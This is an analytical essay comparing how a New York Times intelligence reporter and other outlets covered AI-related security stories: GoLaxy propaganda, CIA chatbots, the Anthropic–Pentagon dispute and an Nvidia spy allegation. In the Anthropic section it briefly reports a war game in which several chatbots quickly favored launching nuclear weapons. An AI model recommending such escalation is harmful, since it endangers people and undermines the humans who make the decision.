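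One explanation is that Barnes's sources have other concerns. Intelligence officials' job is to watch foreign governments, so a reporter who talks to them every day will hear more about China than about unreliable models. This explanation fits the 2025 stories but fits 2026 less well, because by then national security officials were constantly talking about frontier models. In June the Associated Press reported, in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together. John Ratcliffe, the C.I.A. director, compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". But the officials were mostly discussing what the models could do to computer networks, and a reporter could report all of this without mentioning loss of control.

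The other explanation is that different Times reporters cover model safety. Both Anthropic stories ran in the technology section. Adam Satariano is a technology correspondent based in London, and Cade Metz has covered AI for years, while the note under the February story says Barnes covers intelligence agencies and international security. In *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026), CBS News interviewed Roose, who is also known for writing about technology in the Times, about his book on the race to build superintelligence. A book is weak evidence of how a newspaper assigns its stories, but it does show that another Times journalist has written about the subject.

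In the stories available in full, AI safety is discussed only where Barnes shares a byline with technology reporters, which is consistent with both explanations. His colleagues might have brought in Toner because they know such people and he doesn't, or because the paper expected them to cover that part of the story. The explanations also overlap, since a beat gives a reporter both subjects and sources.

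Two kinds of event would help show whether the gap comes from the priorities of Barnes's sources or from a division of labour with the technology reporters. If intelligence officials warned, on their own initiative, that they might lose control of an AI system, the first explanation predicts that Barnes would report the warning prominently. The second predicts that much of the work would go to the technology reporters. The other kind of event is one where outside researchers find a serious fault in an AI system at the C.I.A. and officials refuse to discuss it. Under a division of labour, Barnes would cover the story because the agency is on his beat. If he depends on what officials want to talk about, he would be likely to miss it or leave it alone.

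Anyone with a Times subscription can do a simpler check by looking up the original bylines of the two articles that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. These would show whether Barnes contributed to the Times's coverage of jailbreaks and government reviews. If his name is on either article, much of the gap disappears.

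## How other reporters covered the same events

Reporters writing about the same event have much the same facts to draw on, so comparing their articles makes it easier to see whom each quoted, how certain each made the threat sound and how much doubt each reported. Comparing whole careers would mainly show that reporters cover different subjects. Over a year, a technology correspondent will quote more engineers than an intelligence correspondent will, whatever either thinks about AI.

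Two reporters covering the same event never work under exactly the same conditions. One may have better access, and an editor may want 800 words from one and 3,000 from the other. Beat, format and date can also produce differences in coverage that have nothing to do with how much a reporter trusts officials.

### GoLaxy

The leak from GoLaxy, the Chinese company in Barnes's August 2025 story, allows the closest comparison because two other accounts use the same documents. One is The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, by Dina Temple-Raston, who formerly covered national security and technology for NPR, and the podcast producer Erika Gajda. The Record belongs to Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about such threats and produced the study in Barnes's June 2025 story. The other account is an opinion essay by Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt researchers who studied the leak.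 It first ran in The New York Times and was the source of The Salt Lake Tribune's *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*.

| | Barnes | The Record | Goldstein and Benson's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Unnamed officials, outside experts, GoLaxy | Goldstein and Benson | Goldstein and Benson, GoLaxy |
| Operations in the United States | No evidence of any, according to former officials | "Possibly" under way | Apparently none yet, but GoLaxy may be preparing |
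| Profiles of Congress | 117 current and former members | At least 117 Republican members | At least 117 members |
| Main doubt | The documents do not show how well the campaigns worked | Benson was skeptical at first | The documents contain no sample conversations |

Barnes sounds the least certain of the three. Goldstein and Benson write that AI propaganda is already "operational, sophisticated". They state as fact that GoLaxy used an army of fake profiles in Hong Kong to "correct" people it thought were spreading lies, while Barnes attributes the Hong Kong work to the company's own account. They acknowledge in the essay that there are no sample conversations, so the claim that GoLaxy's personas are almost indistinguishable from real people depends on the company's description of its own product.

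The Record's account lets readers follow how a named person came to the evidence, which isn't possible when the source is an unnamed official. During a conference in April 2025, a colleague sent Goldstein a link. He checked it for malware, found files in Mandarin and pasted parts of them into a large language model to learn what they were. He then took the 399 pages to Benson, who speaks Mandarin and wanted more time before judging them.

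The other two accounts did not use unnamed officials, but they were no calmer than Barnes's. Barnes's officials were firmer than the researchers about GoLaxy's ties to the Chinese state. They said the Communist Party ultimately controlled the company, while Goldstein and Benson wrote that nobody had publicly confirmed formal government control. But the same group of sources also gave the assurance about the United States, whereas Temple-Raston and Gajda left open the possibility that the personas were already in use.

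All three accounts go back to one leak and one university, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. All three give a figure of 117 profiles, which the reporters probably got from the same page, but the accounts differ on whether it covers current and former members of Congress, Republican members, or simply members.

### AI tools inside the spy agencies

Frank Bajak, who covered technology and cybersecurity for the Associated Press, surveyed the intelligence agencies' use of generative AI in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). He quoted seven current or former government employees by name, along with a contractor's chief executive and an outside critic. The comparison with Barnes's January 2025 story about the C.I.A. chatbot is looser, because Bajak's report covers many tools and came out eight months earlier.

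Nand Mulchandani, then the C.I.A.'s chief technology officer, appears in both articles. He told Bajak that because generative models "hallucinate", or make things up, people should treat them like a "crazy, drunk friend". John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, said developers could not guarantee a model had forgotten a piece of personal information. He also worried about deploying a model and discovering two or three years later that it had "some emergent behavior that we did not anticipate".

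In these remarks, two senior officials, one of them a source in Barnes's own article, discussed the technology's faults on the record. That weakens one explanation for why Barnes's stories say little about model safety, which is that intelligence officials have other concerns. Barnes may not have asked about these faults, or may have asked and left out the answers. Mulchandani may also have been more guarded about a particular tool that the agency wanted to publicize than about generative AI in general.

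Bajak also cited people with less reason to defend the programs. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defense intelligence officer, warned that agencies would invite disaster if they adopted generative AI too quickly, because the models only predict and their designers cannot fully explain how they work. Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director of the C.I.A. for analysis, doubted that any president would accept an answer justified by "the black box just told me so". William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, listed earlier "miracle weapons" that had disappointed. Barnes's article included no such outside critics.

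The Associated Press report also has weaknesses, mostly in its coverage of contractors. It opens with a 2019 operation against fentanyl trafficking in which the contractor Rhombus Power used AI to find twice as many suspect companies as human analysts working alone. It then says, without attribution, that Rhombus used generative AI to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. Readers can learn little about a system's accuracy from one correct forecast unless they also know how often its other forecasts were wrong.

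### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Washington Post covered the dispute over military use of Claude around the same time as Barnes's February 2026 story with Satariano and Frenkel. The Post's report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, begins with a Pentagon official asking whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile. It devotes far more space to weapons than the Times's March account of the failed talks did.

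Fifteen of the 46 paragraphs in the Post's report concern weapons, counting missile defense and decisions about nuclear launches. Six mention surveillance, and all six also mention weapons. The Post gave about a third of its space to weapons and 13% to surveillance, compared with roughly 3% and 21% in the Times's March article.

The timing probably explains much of this. The Post wrote before the deadline, when both of Anthropic's conditions were in dispute. The Times was explaining why the talks had failed, and by then the argument was about data on Americans. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* agrees with the Times on that point, although its headline emphasizes the weapons. It also makes the surveillance easier to picture by describing how the Pentagon could combine people's chatbot questions, Google searches, movements and credit card purchases.

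The Post covers reliability only a little better than the Times. It reports Dario Amodei's view that AI is not yet dependable enough to run weapons without endangering troops and civilians. It also mentions a war game at King's College London in which versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini quickly favored launching nuclear weapons. The war game is useful because it is evidence about how models behave, whereas Amodei's statement is one side's position in a negotiation. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, then points out that even if a person stays in charge of the launch, it is still unclear how much the model's advice will sway that person.

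The Post also depends on unnamed people. A single defense official supplied the paraphrase of Amodei's answer to the missile question, which was roughly that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defense uses. Readers cannot tell who is right about this exchange, which is the one in the headline. The Post balances this with five named specialists, but it identifies three of them as former government officials.

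### Nvidia and Chinese intelligence

On October 29, 2026, the Times reported that US intelligence had tied Alice Huang, a business contact of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, to Beijing. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that bought Nvidia's chips. Sellers (2026), in *Nvidia CEO targeted Chinese honeytrap plot*, mentions six bylines but names only Jonathan Swan and Maggie Haberman. Barnes's byline is unconfirmed, so the article is evidence about the Times's coverage, not his. He co-wrote a follow-up in November.

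Half of the story came from ordinary business reporting. *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026) excerpts an interview in which Tripp Mickle, who covers Silicon Valley, and Ana Swanson, who covers trade, described starting in August 2025 with industry talk about a company they had never heard of. They did research in Chinese and obtained trade records showing very large shipments of Nvidia's most advanced chips from California to Malaysia. That October the Times reported that US officials were examining whether Megaspeed was helping Chinese companies get around export restrictions.

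Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the date in 2025 when Nvidia says it cut the company off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News looked into the company's premises in *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China*. But shipping records and vacant offices can't show whether Alice Huang passed information to Chinese intelligence. For that claim, the Times relied on unnamed people briefed on US surveillance. Readers impressed by the trade records could easily trust it more than its own evidence justified.

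Nvidia and China both denied the report. Nvidia told ABC News that its chief executive talks with thousands of customers' executives a year and that these meetings were not unusual (*Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted*, 2026). It also said regional customers like Megaspeed receive "zero information relevant to national security", according to Euronews' *China rejects report of spy plot targeting Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). An Nvidia spokesman said the allegations of chip diversion had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Bloomberg's figures do not prove that any chips reached China, but they are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's account that it cut off Megaspeed. China's Foreign Ministry called the reports baseless smears.

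NPR had not confirmed the Times's reporting. Desmond Shum, a Hong Kong businessman, told NPR that Alice Huang was too indiscreet on social media to be a professional spy and was more likely a front for large commercial deals. His argument does not rule out the possibility that Huang, without being a trained spy, reported to an intelligence officer when asked.

The independent journalist Ken Klippenstein made the most detailed attack on the sourcing. In *Jensen Huang Spy Story Is a Hoax* (2026), he argued that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who favored a harder line on China, had turned ambiguous intercepts into a firm accusation in a classified memo whose contents then leaked. He noted that Attorney General Todd Blanche denied that anyone at the Justice Department had called the woman accused of spying a Chinese asset. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities there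 had investigated her and found no basis for prosecution. Klippenstein's central claim, that US intelligence never concluded she was a spy, also comes from unnamed sources.

Reuters gave the clearest account of what the officials disagreed about. In its article, reprinted by AsiaOne as *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), five unnamed people say that the agencies accepted the same underlying facts, including her contact with people linked to China's Ministry of State Security, but interpreted them differently. The F.B.I. assessed that the intelligence did not show she was a Chinese intelligence officer or asset. The C.I.A. found no clear evidence that she had sensitive information or was passing it on, but left open the possibility that such evidence would emerge. Other officials thought the contact itself was a sign of cooperation.

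"Hoax" is therefore too strong, but the Times had claimed more than the agencies' shared evidence supported. In a passage that Sellers quotes, the October report refers to "the revelation that she was feeding information directly to Beijing". "Revelation" implies that this was settled, but the F.B.I. and C.I.A. did not accept it, at least by late November. In *黄仁勋事件中，遥遥领先的纽约时报*, the Chinese media blog 扯氮集 (2026) similarly complained that the Times's headlines had dropped words like "alleged" while The Washington Post mostly kept them. The blog gave no count, and its author admits to disliking the Times. The November story that Barnes co-wrote had a more careful headline, which referred to her "contacts" with a spy agency.

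On December 5, C.I.A. director John Ratcliffe spoke about the case on the record. The Times reported that he had "broadly confirmed the ties" to Chinese intelligence, according to Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties* (2026). *Enough With the Implausible 'Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy' Spin* (Geraghty, 2026) argues that this weakens the doubters' case, because Ratcliffe would be unlikely to have discussed Huang with congressional leaders if she had posed no danger. But those leaders had reason to ask about her once the story was on front pages, and Megaspeed's chip purchases were a separate security question.

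Ratcliffe's remarks support the claim that she had ties to Chinese intelligence, which even the skeptical agencies accepted, but they are weaker evidence that she passed secrets. He also stressed that Chinese nationals must share information with their country's intelligence services, but that duty applies to every Chinese citizen, so it doesn't show what she did.

### Effects of beat, format and date

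In two of the comparisons, where the US government was using the AI, other reporters gave more attention than Barnes did to what the models might get wrong. Bajak did so at length and the Post did so briefly. Barnes was the most doubtful of the writers who covered GoLaxy, a Chinese product. If this pattern held across more stories, it would mean that he questions a foreign government's tools more closely than his own government's. But the Post's lead is only a paragraph or so, and Barnes shared the Anthropic bylines with two technology reporters, so most of the evidence comes from a single article about a chatbot.

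The format could explain that article, since a survey of 18 agencies has room for critics, while a feature on one new program tends to focus on the people who built it. The date may matter too, because chatbots' invented answers were a more prominent worry in May 2024 than in January 2025, when Ratcliffe was telling senators that the C.I.A. had fallen behind. The reporters' beats are a weaker explanation, since Bajak got his warnings from the same kind of official that Barnes interviews.

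Format also helps explain why the other GoLaxy accounts sound confident. Goldstein and Benson were arguing for government action, and Temple-Raston and Gajda told the story through the two men who had found the threat. In the Nvidia report, though, the division of work closely follows the reporters' beats. The Silicon Valley and trade reporters described finding the company and its shipping records, which other newsrooms could then investigate.

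Like Barnes, the Post and Reuters used unnamed people to cover this sort of national security dispute. The Record and the Associated Press mostly didn't need to, because researchers and officials were willing to give their names. The closest comparison on the same beat and at about the same time is between the Reuters report on Alice Huang and the story Barnes co-wrote a few days earlier. Both used unnamed people to describe secret intelligence, and the most helpful part of the Reuters report was its account of which agency held which view.
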